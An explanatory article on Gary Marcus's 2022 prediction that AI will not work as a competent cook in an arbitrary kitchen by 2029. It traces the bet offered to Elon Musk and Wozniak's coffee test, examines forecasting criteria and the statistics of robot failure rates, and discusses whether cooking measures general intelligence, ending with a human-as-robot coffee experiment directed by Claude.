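# Gary Marcus's kitchen test for general AI: can a robot cook in any kitchen by 2029?

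## The bet with Musk and the coffee test behind it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's forecasts, predicted in May 2022 that no AI in 2029 would be able to "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen." This cook task is third on a list of five things he expected AI to keep failing at. He wrote the list to settle a bet about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind, as opposed to a program that only plays chess or folds proteins.

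At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, wrote on Twitter that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) gives the full wording, which also mentions people on Mars. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter dated 31 May, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 at even odds that AGI would not arrive by then.

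Most of the letter argues that seven years is too short. Musk had said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years off, and by Marcus's account had said much the same every year since. Marcus gets to the terms of the bet only at the end. "AGI" was too vague a term to bet on, so he defined it as an intelligence that would be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence." Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind who helped bring the term "AGI" into use, said he was happy with this definition. Reliability is the hardest part of it to meet. A machine that makes a decent dinner four nights out of five and burns it on the fifth may well be flexible, but it is less reliable than a competent human cook.

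A definition like that still gives a judge nothing to check, and the five tasks were there to fix this. In short form, Marcus predicted that AI in 2029 would be unable to:

1. watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
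4. reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description, or by talking with a user who is no expert, without just gluing existing libraries together;
5. take any proof from the mathematical literature, as mathematicians write it, and turn it into symbols that a computer can verify.

Marcus adapted the list from one that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events. Metaculus has since set its own criteria for the cooking task. Marcus ordered the five tasks from the easiest for most humans to those that take real expertise, so cooking sits in the middle, harder than following a film and easier than formalizing a proof. He does not claim in the letter that machines will master the tasks in the same order.

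AI wins the bet by doing at least three of the five tasks, whether the AI is Musk's or anyone else's. Marcus argued that an AI that did only one or two could not fairly be called *generally* intelligent. In June 2024 he added a clarification to the letter that a single system has to do all three. The terms that The Next Web reprinted in June 2022 have no such clause, though Marcus presents it as what he had obviously meant. The clause rules out what *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) called the "big switch statement", a set of separate narrow programs, one for each task, joined by code that picks the right one. The clause doesn't define a single system. If a language model reads the recipe and a separately trained robot controller does the chopping, a bettor could argue either way about whether they count as one.

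Within days, Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the first $100,000 and others brought the pool to half a million, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, published in Fortune. They also restated the tasks, changing the arbitrary kitchen to "any old random kitchen," which is probably the best explanation of "arbitrary" that Marcus has given. Kevin Kelly, co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager on its website beside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades and is far more hopeful about it than Marcus, tweeted that passing the tests would signify real progress. He was endorsing the tasks, whereas Legg had endorsed only the definition, but this is weaker than agreeing that passing three of them amounts to AGI.

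A week after the letter, Marcus had still not heard from Musk, and there is no sign that Musk ever answered it. Two larger offers also went unanswered. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* reports that Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, that another backer, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million, and that the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's people about it and got no reply. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at everything digital that "doesn't require shaping atoms," which excludes cooking. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says that Musk did not respond to a second million-dollar offer either.

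Musk never accepted Marcus's offer, so strictly speaking there is no bet. Under the 2022 terms, no money is staked on the cooking task, and no referee is assigned to judge it.

### Wozniak's cup of coffee

In the letter, Marcus describes the cook task as an extension of "Steve Wozniak's cup of coffee benchmark." Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, was predicting what robots would never do, not proposing a benchmark. The remark comes from a July 2007 interview, which Adams and colleagues cite from PC World of 19 July. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post written four days later, credits the interview to the Brazilian magazine IDG Now and quotes it at length. Asked whether the age of intelligent machines was coming, Wozniak said that it was, very slowly, and that each robot would be good at a single job. But he said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of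 coffee, never."

His reason was that a person making a cup of coffee draws on what they have learned over 10 or 20 years of life. He listed the steps a machine would have to manage: get to the house, see where it is going, open the door properly, take a wrong turn, come back, find the kitchen, and work out which object might be the coffee machine. He thought nobody could program all this and that a robot would have to learn it, partly by watching people make coffee.

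The blogger at Charcoal Design thought this didn't follow, because a task can be complicated without a machine having to learn it the way a child does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, never learned the game as he had. Its programmers learned what it needed and wrote that into the program. The same approach might work for a kitchen once engineers understand it well enough. This is a good objection, and whether a robot could pass the coffee test through exhaustive preparation, with no general intelligence, has remained an open question. Wozniak himself softened. Assembly Magazine later reported that he dared an entrepreneur to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup, which he called a suitable goal for a 15-year-old inventor.

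The remark turned into a test in October 2009, when a group of AGI researchers held a workshop at the University of Tennessee to look for tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded program could not. The obvious candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, but some thought it was too hard and missed the point because it rewards fooling a judge. The Foresight Institute's report *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the alternative that its author proposed at the workshop, the "Wozniak Test."

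In the coffee test, a robot starts at the door of an ordinary house or apartment. It must ring or knock, explain why it is there, and wait to be invited in. The householder has agreed to the test but has no tie to the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robots. The robot must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and will have to ask how the householder takes their coffee, but nobody may help it physically.

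According to the Foresight post, the test is hard less because of any one skill than because nobody sets up the problem for the robot. Researchers in vision, planning or speech normally work on a problem that someone has already defined, but here "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them." The post also answers the Charcoal Design objection on economic grounds. Engineers could probably hand-code most of the skills, but anyone who only wanted coffee would do better to build a coffeemaker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass is to build a machine that learns household chores in general. For comparison, the author guessed that a 10-year-old with a week of practice in various homes could pass in the vast majority of houses.

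The economic argument is weaker than it seems because it assumes that a builder wants a useful product. A company that wanted the publicity of passing a famous test might spend a lot of money on a robot that can only make coffee.

Adams and colleagues, with Goertzel among the twelve signatories, took the scenario over almost word for word in 2012. The Foresight post had called it a *pons asinorum*, the old name for an early proof in Euclid that weak students never got past. The 2012 article made it the equivalent of a Turing test for AGI with a body, and broke the errand into parts that a judge could score. The robot must not bump into people, furniture or pets, and must react properly if it has knocked at the wrong door, nobody is home, or it is not welcome. It must also cope with incomplete equipment, and know, for instance, that a drip pot works without its top and a percolator does not.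 No robot was close at the time. The Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?* expressed doubt that even the PR2, a well-known research robot, could come near passing, and predicted that robots would be usable in another decade and skillful a decade after that.

Both the institute and the 2012 article treat the coffee test as part of a broader, older proposal. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested that the field replace the Turing test with an "employment test" of whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Progress toward human-level AI would be the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. The Foresight Institute quotes his sample of occupations from a public job bank, which includes paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper, home health aide and dishwasher, and points out that "maid and housekeeping cleaner" already covers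 the coffee test and more. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that automating all those jobs was far too hard, and he answered by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

Marcus's cooking test falls about halfway between Wozniak's coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. It keeps Wozniak's unfamiliar kitchen but replaces making one drink with working as a cook. There are only a handful of ways to make coffee, and a patient engineer could list most of them. Dishes are too varied to list, and a cook has to decide what to make from whatever is in the cupboard. Making coffee also takes little force and no blade, and the heating usually needs no supervision. A cook has to cut through a squash and then slice a tomato without crushing it, using a stranger's blunt knife and slippery board, and has to judge the heat of a pan on an unfamiliar stove. Coffee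 can mostly wait, but onions keep browning while the robot looks for a colander, and a meal with three parts has to be ready all at once. Working as a cook also means doing this day after day, so a single good video proves much less than it would for coffee.

Marcus's task is easier than the coffee test in one respect, because his cook does not have to knock, explain itself, find its way through the house or ask anyone how they want their food. The coffee test also has a paragraph of rules, while Marcus wrote none and described the cook and the kitchen with only one adjective each.

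### The other four tasks in late 2026

AI could win on Marcus's terms without cooking, since any three of the other four tasks would be enough, and the single-system clause is no great obstacle when one general-purpose model can already handle text, images, code and mathematics. Forecasters have thought such a win very likely. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's achievements would happen before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. Since 2022 AI has improved fastest at the tasks on his list that need the most expertise. It now writes programs far longer than 10,000 lines and proves new theorems in a form that a computer can check, but neither is quite what he asked for. Porting an existing program, or building one under an engineer's supervision, is different from reliably producing bug-free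 code for someone who cannot read it. And a model that writes its own proof can choose a route that formalizes well, whereas "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" means following other people's arguments in any field, including the steps they left out as too obvious. The film and the novel look closer, but Marcus never said how many films, or how many wrong answers "reliably" allows. He also has a separate ten-task bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which includes a stricter version of the film task. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of those ten in 2025, and a 2026 forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him saying that as far as he knew none had yet done any. If he cannot say whether the count for 2025 was four or zero, a verdict on the 2022 list will depend heavily on who is judging,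 though the proofs and the code, which he ranked as hardest for people, already look closer than the cooking.

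## What would count as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen

Marcus planned to settle the ground rules with Musk once Musk accepted the bet, so the cook task still has no agreed standard for passing. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage left the verdict on a later bet to a panel of judges, but nobody appointed a panel for the kitchen task. The most detailed rules come from the forecaster Matthew Barnett, who had put all five of Marcus's predictions on Metaculus by June 2022, when the blog Astral Codex Ten reported on them.

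Barnett had to write resolution criteria, the conditions under which a forecasting question settles as yes or no. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, reproduces them. The answer is yes if all of this happens before 1 January 2030:

- Somebody gives a public and credible demonstration of a robot cooking in at least three kitchens that it did not see during training. These have to be ordinary kitchens of a kind familiar to people.
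- The robot prepares at least twenty non-trivial dishes. Each comes from an ordinary cookbook, combines at least three ingredients, and takes more preparation than putting things on a plate and microwaving them.
- It fails on no more than 1% of dishes. A failure is anything that stops it from making "the intended edible and familiar dish."
- It needs at most a week in a kitchen to learn where things are and how to use them.
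- It makes meals within 130% of a professional cook's average time, and doesn't serve them cold or stale by accident. If there is no data on cooks' times, a cookbook's times or the judgment of professional cooks will do.

Metaculus's administrators have discretion over whether a robot has met these conditions. None of the conditions covers human help, so the administrators would have to decide whether a dish counts if a person opens a jar for the robot or steers it from another city.

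### Competent

A competent cook gets ordinary dishes right nearly every time but need not be brilliant. Barnett sets a lower standard for the food itself, and would accept a gray steak with lumpy gravy because it is edible and familiar. He is stricter about consistency than most people would be with a human. At a 1% failure rate, a household that cooks one dish a night throws away three or four dinners a year, and many competent cooks probably fail more often than that in a kitchen they have used for only a week. Since Marcus asks for human-level reliability, the fair way to set the acceptable failure rate would be to measure how often human cooks fail with the same recipes in the same unfamiliar kitchens.

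Marcus gave no time limit, but some limit is necessary, because without one a robot could pass even if it took all afternoon to make an omelette. Under Barnett's limit, a dish that takes a professional 40 minutes has to be ready in 52. Many good home cooks would miss that because they chop slowly.

Barnett is too lenient on safety. Marcus warned in his letter that every home is different and "each poses its own safety risks," but a robot that leaves the gas on, or slices salad on the board where it has just cut up raw chicken, can still produce an edible dish. UK regulations set a higher standard for ships' cooks. They require a qualified cook on ships with ten or more crew that operate more than 60 miles from a safe haven, and the government's *MSN 1846 (M) Amendment 1* lists what that cook must learn. One annex is devoted to food safety and covers cross-contamination, spoilage, allergens,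 and the right temperatures for storing, cooking, chilling and reheating. The required level is no higher than that of school exams taken at 16, but a judge who sees only the finished dish can check almost none of this.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, likewise warns that completing a task doesn't show that a robot is safe. A better rule would count a dangerous act as a failure even if the meal turns out well. Builders can also make a robot safe by keeping it away from danger. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the head of 1X said its NEO home robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. That restriction is sensible for a household helper, but it rules out most cooking.

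### Working as a cook

"Work as" describes a job, and a job takes more than one recipe. Bluewater, a company that assesses ship's cooks, examines them on skills including menu planning, special diets, cultural and religious requirements, and soups and sauces. Barnett's twenty dishes are a decent repertoire for a household, but he doesn't make clear whether he means twenty in each kitchen or twenty altogether, which would be about seven in each. He also lets the builder pick the dishes, so a company could choose twenty soups and stews that require little more than chopping, stirring and simmering. The test would be much better if a judge opened the cookbook at random once the robot was in the kitchen.

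Barnett doesn't require the timing, planning or washing up that a working cook has to manage. A robot could make its twenty dishes on twenty separate days, with people cleaning and restocking in between. His criteria are clearly looser here than Marcus's wording, which suggests at least a full shift. *Physical AI* points out that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, and that reliability over a short task doesn't guarantee reliability over days.

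### An arbitrary kitchen

Marcus and Wadhwa's phrase "random kitchen" suggests that an arbitrary kitchen is one drawn by lot. Marcus can't have meant "arbitrary" in the mathematical sense, where a claim has to hold for whichever kitchen an opponent picks, because an opponent could pick a student flat with one warped pan, where most competent humans would struggle too.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes how such a test works in general. The evaluator fixes a distribution of environments, samples some of them independently, scores the robot from 0 to 1 in each, and uses the scores to estimate its average over the whole distribution. For kitchens, the distribution is hard to choose. If it covers every home in the world, the robot will sometimes have to cook over charcoal, whereas the kitchens of Californians who volunteer for robot trials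 will be modern and probably tidy. Homes are a better reading of the test than restaurants, even though most professional cooks work in restaurants, because Marcus was extending a test about making coffee in a house and wrote about domestic robots in the same letter.

Barnett avoids the problem by asking for only three kitchens, and he doesn't say who chooses them. A company could inspect fifty and film in the three that suited its robot. The week of learning makes the test easier still, since a human cook would need only about an hour to look around. Barnett allows "runtime learning" without defining it, so engineers might spend the week recording demonstrations in the test kitchen and retraining the robot every night. The kitchen would then hardly count as unseen, because it would have supplied training data. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluators state in advance whether a robot may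 use demonstrations, exploration or changes to its neural network at the test site, and report results with and without such adaptation separately.

### What sixty perfect dishes would prove

Suppose a robot cooks twenty dishes in each of three kitchens and spoils none. If Barnett meant the failure rate within the demonstration, the robot has passed. A single failure in any run of fewer than 100 dishes is more than 1%, so it could not have spoiled even one. But sixty dishes are weak evidence of how often the robot would fail in the long run.

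If a robot spoils a fraction p of its dishes, and each dish is an independent trial, the chance that it cooks n dishes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence, a perfect run rules out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate not ruled out is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Physical AI* approximates as 3/n. After sixty dishes without a failure, that rate is about 4.9%, so the robot might still ruin nearly one dish in twenty. To bring the rate below 1%, the robot would have to cook 299 dishes in a row without a failure.

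| Perfect dishes in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of this run if the true rate is 2% | Chance of this run if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 67% | 82% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% | 55% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 5% |

A good robot could easily fail the strict test. One that fails on exactly 1% of dishes, which is all Barnett asks, would complete the run of 299 only one time in twenty. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to spoil no more than about one dish in 430. A judge could allow for some bad luck by making the test longer. By the exact method that *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to certify AI controllers, a robot that spoiled one dish would have to cook 473 in all to show a failure rate below 1%. Few robotics experiments are that long. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, calculates that estimating a success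 rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials.

All of these figures depend on failures being independent, which they won't be in a kitchen. A robot that can't work the stove in one house will spoil every hot dish there. In the worst case, where each kitchen goes entirely well or entirely badly, the sixty dishes amount to three trials, and three successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% of kitchens. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 kitchens without a failure. Adding kitchens would therefore improve a test of "arbitrary" far more than adding dishes. Adcock (2026), who runs the robot maker Figure, announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to try household tasks without new training. Cooking successfully in all 30 would lower the limit to 9.5%, though only for homes like those in the sample.

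A 1% failure rate is also harder to reach than it sounds, because a dish takes many steps. Suppose a stew takes forty, such as finding the pan, peeling the onion and lighting the stove. If the robot gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the stew, it will finish about 67% of its stews (0.99^40). To finish 99% of them, it would need to get about 99.975% of steps right, or make one error in roughly 4,000 steps.

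Real cooking allows more errors, because a cook can correct many of them, such as by picking up a dropped spoon. If the robot notices and repairs nine errors in ten, 99.75% accuracy per step is enough, or one error in 400 steps. With the same repair rate, the robot that gets 99% of steps right would succeed at 96% of stews instead of 67%, so its builders might gain more by teaching it to recover than by perfecting each movement. But some errors, such as burning garlic, can't be repaired, and every repair uses some of the 130% time allowance. Errors also tend to cluster. A robot that misjudges a stove's heat once will probably do so again at the next step. For a given error rate, clustering leaves more dishes without errors but concentrates the ruined ones in particular kitchens, which a demonstration in three kitchens could easily miss.

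### Borderline cases

Reheating is the easiest case to rule out. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes the SeeLight S1, a robot that fetched bread and microwaved fried chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan. Barnett's clause about microwaves excludes this, and it also fails on Marcus's wording because somebody else had cooked the chicken. Heating a frozen lasagne in the oven would not count either.

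A purpose-built robotic kitchen may well cook competently. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) describes a machine in Changsha that makes chili fried pork in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning. It would pass the task as Astral Codex Ten summarized it, "Work as a cook in a kitchen," which omits Marcus's words "competent" and "arbitrary." It fails Marcus's version and Barnett's because it can't use anyone else's kitchen. The humanoid robot in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did work in an unseen kitchen, which it tidied with guidance from a general-purpose AI model, but it didn't cook anything.

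Private chefs can bring their own knives without seeming less competent, and Barnett has no rule against a robot bringing its own pans. But a robot that also brings a chopping board, a scale and a portable stove that it controls by radio needs little from the house except a countertop and a socket. A reasonable limit would be whatever a visiting cook might carry in a knife roll, with everything else coming out of the cupboards. A robot that keeps to this limit can pass the test as Marcus worded it. One that brings a full set of equipment can't, though it might pass Barnett's criteria if the administrators were lenient.

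Teleoperation, where a person controls the robot from a distance, is harder to judge. In November 2026 the founder of Tau Robotics posted an uncut video, shown at four times normal speed, of a humanoid robot making him a burger and tidying up. Edwards (2026) reports in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* that a remote operator guides the robot's AI at various levels. ABC7 San Francisco's *You can hire these humanoid robots to clean your home* (2026) had already described a person operating the company's cleaning robots from a central location with help from AI. Marcus's prediction is about what AI can do, so a burger made with a remote operator's help doesn't count, and one recipe wouldn't be enough in any case.

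A robot that cooks nineteen dishes alone and calls an operator for the twentieth has a better case, and it might make a good product, but each rescued dish should count as a failure. Marcus argues at length in his letter that current AI handles common situations well but does badly in the long tail, the many situations that are each too rare to supply much training data. An operator who takes over in those situations is doing the part he predicted AI would fail at. This robot would have about three failures in sixty dishes, far too many for Barnett's 1%. Its record would look perfect if the builder didn't disclose the rescues, which is a good reason to follow *Physical AI* in reporting assisted successes separately. Answering the robot's questions shouldn't count as a rescue, since the coffee test allows it and any visiting cook might ask where the colander is.

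If a recipe calls for buttermilk and there isn't any, a competent cook sours some milk with lemon juice or makes something else. Marcus includes resourcefulness in his definition of AGI, so a robot that stops and waits for a delivery fails by his standard. Barnett's criteria don't test this, since the organizers can stock the fridge beforehand. They might even penalize a robot for sensibly switching to another dish, because that wouldn't be the "intended" one. Substitutions can also be dangerous, such as replacing some of the flour in a cake with ground almonds when a guest has a nut allergy.

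An unfamiliar induction hob is a fair test. It heats only magnetic pans, it often has flat touch controls, and many models cut out when the cook lifts the pan. Someone who has only used gas will be puzzled for a few minutes and then work it out. A robot that needs five days and a hundred attempts still passes under Barnett's one-week rule. It shouldn't pass on Marcus's wording, because a competent cook would have dinner ready the same evening.

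Training in thousands of other kitchens shouldn't disqualify a robot, since human cooks have years of practice elsewhere. Barnett excludes only the test kitchens from training, and Marcus excludes nothing, so a robot trained this way would pass under either version if it cooked well in randomly chosen kitchens. *Physical AI* cautions that even an "unseen" cup may resemble examples from training, so the builder should publish what the training covered. If nearly every stove and drawer in the test had a close match in the training data, passing would show that the robot can cook in ordinary homes, but it would be much weaker evidence that the robot could handle a kitchen unlike any in its training.

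## Whether cooking tests general intelligence or only robotics

Marcus put cooking on his list because he thinks that doing it well in any home takes a flexible mind. He never sets the argument out step by step, but all the steps are in Marcus's letter to Musk:

1. Every home is different.
2. A robot that works in many homes will therefore keep running into situations that are individually rare.
3. AI that depends on data does badly in rare situations, because it has had few examples to learn from.
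4. So a robot that cooks reliably in any home must be able to reason its way through situations it has never met.

His evidence that AI does badly in rare situations came mostly from cars. In a 2016 interview that he quotes in the letter, he said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow and rain. He also reminded Musk of a Tesla that had recently crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport after its owner summoned it. He thinks people cope better because they have many ways of reasoning from incomplete information. A general-purpose domestic robot would need an AI "way beyond what you would need for a car," since roads follow much the same pattern from town to town.

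### The long tail at home

Many of the differences between homes don't matter to a cook. Most modern kitchens have worktops at about the same height, and a robot that can see will manage whether the fridge is on the left or the right. Smaller differences are more awkward, like a drawer that sticks, a stove with one dead burner, or flour in a jar labeled "sugar." The comparison with cars only partly supports Marcus. Homes are harder in one respect, because a cook has to handle nearly everything in the room, while a car has to avoid touching anything. But unlike a car at speed, a kitchen robot can usually stop while it works out what to do next.

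Marcus doesn't give the numbers needed to work out how often rare situations come up. Suppose that a thousand rare situations could each spoil a dinner, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on a given night, independently of the others. Then 63% of dinners will involve at least one (1 − 0.999^1000), and a robot would have to handle about 99% of the situations correctly to keep its failures down to 1% of dinners. If each situation is ten times rarer, fewer than 10% of dinners involve one, and handling 90% of the situations correctly is enough. Marcus's argument therefore holds only if rare situations are common enough that a robot that mishandled a tenth of them would fail too often.

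The claim that data-driven AI fails in rare situations has become the most dated since 2022. One answer to it is more data, because a situation that is rare in one home will turn up many times in a large enough collection of homes. If 2,740 households let a robot record dinner every night for a year, the builder would have a million dinners, and an oddity that occurs once in 10,000 dinners would appear about a hundred times. The remaining problem is trouble of a kind that nobody has recorded. The builder could estimate how often it will occur by dividing the number of kinds of trouble that appeared exactly once by the number of dinners, a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20,000 kinds appeared once in the million dinners, roughly one future dinner in fifty will bring something new. A robot that spoils all of those dinners can't get its failure rate down to 1%, however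 well it handles the others.

Recording a million real dinners would be expensive, so a builder might try simulation. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the robot maker Figure trained a robot to walk in a simulator. Figure collected what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. Lee adds that this works less well for many other tasks. Cooking is probably one of them, because the simulator would have to accurately model how dough stretches and how an onion falls apart under a knife.

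The other answer is that reasoning and learning from data have turned out to be less separate than Marcus assumed. He told Musk that the field would have to move past its heavy dependence on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. But the general-purpose models of 2026 are products of deep learning, and some can now control robots they were not built for. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues note in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026) that OpenAI's Astra has beaten the best vision-language-action models at handling objects, even though those are neural networks built specifically to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that general models are improving fast at such work, with Astra scoring 33 percentage points higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 24 points higher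 than Opus 5.

This counts against Marcus's claim about data but lends some support to his conclusion. If a general model can outdo the specialists, flexible reasoning probably helps a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, even if that reasoning came from the kind of training he distrusted.

### A mind without hands

A reader who commented on the letter in 2022 pointed out that Marcus's prediction about cooking could easily come true because somebody might build AGI before anybody builds a robot with good enough hands. The AI would then be unable to cook without being any less intelligent, so cooking can't be a necessary condition for AGI.

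Marcus seems to have accepted at least part of this. When he and Brundage drew up their ten-task bet on AI at the end of 2027, they left out tasks that involve physical action, such as "making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen." They wanted "to avoid making this bet hinge on unpredictable advances in hardware," and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They also agreed that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so an AI could provide that evidence without ever cooking. But four of the tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-caliber books, are at the limit of what the most able humans can do, and an AI would have to do at least two of those four to reach eight.

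Marcus went further in October 2025, when he and 32 co-authors published a definition of AGI that deliberately leaves out physical skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." It divides this into ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, and tests AI with tasks adapted from those psychologists use on people. It excludes motor skills and touch to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors."

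An AI could therefore score 100% on a definition that Marcus signed and be unable to crack an egg. He was one of 33 signatories and may still hold his own 2022 definition, but that one doesn't mention hands either. It requires only flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability. The cooking task is better understood as evidence of general intelligence than as part of its definition. Cooking well in any kitchen would be considerable evidence of a robot's intelligence, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, because a robot may drop the pan only because its fingers are bad.

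Excluding motor skill still leaves most of the mental work of cooking. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, learning a sequence of steps, and searching a cluttered scene, and one of their sample questions is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. They also test a little movement, by measuring how quickly and accurately the AI moves a mouse pointer. GPT-5, a leading model when they wrote, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. That weakness would matter in a stranger's kitchen, where a cook should remember from one day to the next where she found the colander.

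Other definitions treat the body similarly. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions and case studies of AGI in 2023, including Wozniak's, and concluded that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite. Google DeepMind, which published the 2023 work, followed it with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which measures progress against a list of cognitive abilities. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes a "Helen-Hawking model," named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, in which an AI has a human-level mind but doesn't need human-level senses or dexterity. It would still need some way to act on the world, such as a screen, keyboard and mouse.

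Examples like Hawking's also suggest a reply to the reader's objection. Somebody who can't use their hands can still run a kitchen by telling another person what to chop, asking how the sauce smells and saying when to turn the fish. An AI with a human-level mind should be able to do this too, and if it can't, its lack of hands doesn't explain the failure. This is a good reply, but it changes the test, since Marcus predicted that AI would be unable to cook and said nothing about giving directions. The result would also depend on the helper's skill, since a person told to fry onions until they are soft already knows when to stop.

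Teleoperation is a cleaner test of the hardware. If a person at the controls can cook a meal with a particular robot, its hands are good enough for that meal, and any shortfall when it works alone must be in the AI. Tau Robotics' humanoid made a burger with a remote operator's guidance, which suggests that existing robot hands are good enough to make a burger, if slowly.

An AI could win the bet without cooking, but Marcus would still be more likely to win if robots were too clumsy to cook. If an AI had an even chance at each of the five tasks, independently of the others, it would have a 50% chance of doing at least three. If it couldn't cook, it would have to do at least three of the remaining four, and its chance would fall to about 31%.

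### A cook that can do nothing else

The opposite worry, also raised about the coffee test, is that a robot could pass and still be narrow. A company might train a system on tens of thousands of kitchens until it cooked well in nearly any of them, yet the system might be no help with a novel or a proof. Working out how to use an unfamiliar stove takes flexible reasoning, but it doesn't show that a robot can reason about other subjects. Bhamidipaty and colleagues include chauffeuring passengers among the jobs that specialized robots already do, so a machine can handle rare situations well enough to go into service without being generally intelligent.

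Marcus's bet requires a single system to do three of the five tasks, so a system that could only cook would fail. But the rule excludes that system by requiring other tasks, and does not make cooking alone a test of generality.

The rule also doesn't settle whether a language model and a separate robot controller count as one system. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes that pairing, with a vision-language-action model as the controller, as the standard design for advanced robots. Marcus can hardly object to a system merely because it has parts, since he approvingly quotes the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl in his letter, who wrote that "the mind is not one thing."

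The later bet between Marcus and Brundage has a more usable rule, which allows some tailoring to each task at a reasonable cost but not "a completely bespoke system designed for a single task." Under that rule, a general model that sends commands to a ready-made arm controller would probably count as one system, but a kitchen robot with an unrelated chatbot added would not.

### Lending the AI a body

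In December 2025 philh, a user of the forum LessWrong, tested whether a language model could pass the coffee test with a person acting as the robot. Standing just inside the front door of a London flat, philh sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 a photo and asked for directions. Under the rules, philh would follow simple instructions, such as going through a door or pushing a button, ask for clarification of anything harder, and take new photos on request.

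Claude did manage to guide philh through making coffee. It sent philh into several wrong rooms before it found the kitchen, and it mistook a saucepan for an electric kettle and a Thermos mug for a French press. It also chose a jar of cocoa that stood beside the coffee, but caught the mistake because it had asked to see the jar before going on. It never asked to look around the whole kitchen, so it never saw the counter with the real kettle and settled for boiling water in the saucepan. When philh could hear gas but saw no flame, Claude correctly told philh to turn it off immediately. It then sent philh to find a lighter, although the stove had an ignition button, and gave directions for the back right burner while the pan stood on the front right. Philh eventually moved the pan. After philh added milk and sugar without being told to, the result was "a perfectly okay mug of coffee."

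A commenter on the post counted three mistakes that Claude could not get past without human help: it failed to find its way between rooms, confused the two burners, and at the end mistook other containers, possibly of salt, for bottles of milk. The commenter guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes for the whole job, which works out to one such mistake every 2.3 minutes. If mistakes arrive at random at that rate, Claude has an even chance of lasting about 1.6 minutes without one (2.3 × ln 2). With only three mistakes to go on, the commenter's 95% range was wide, from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

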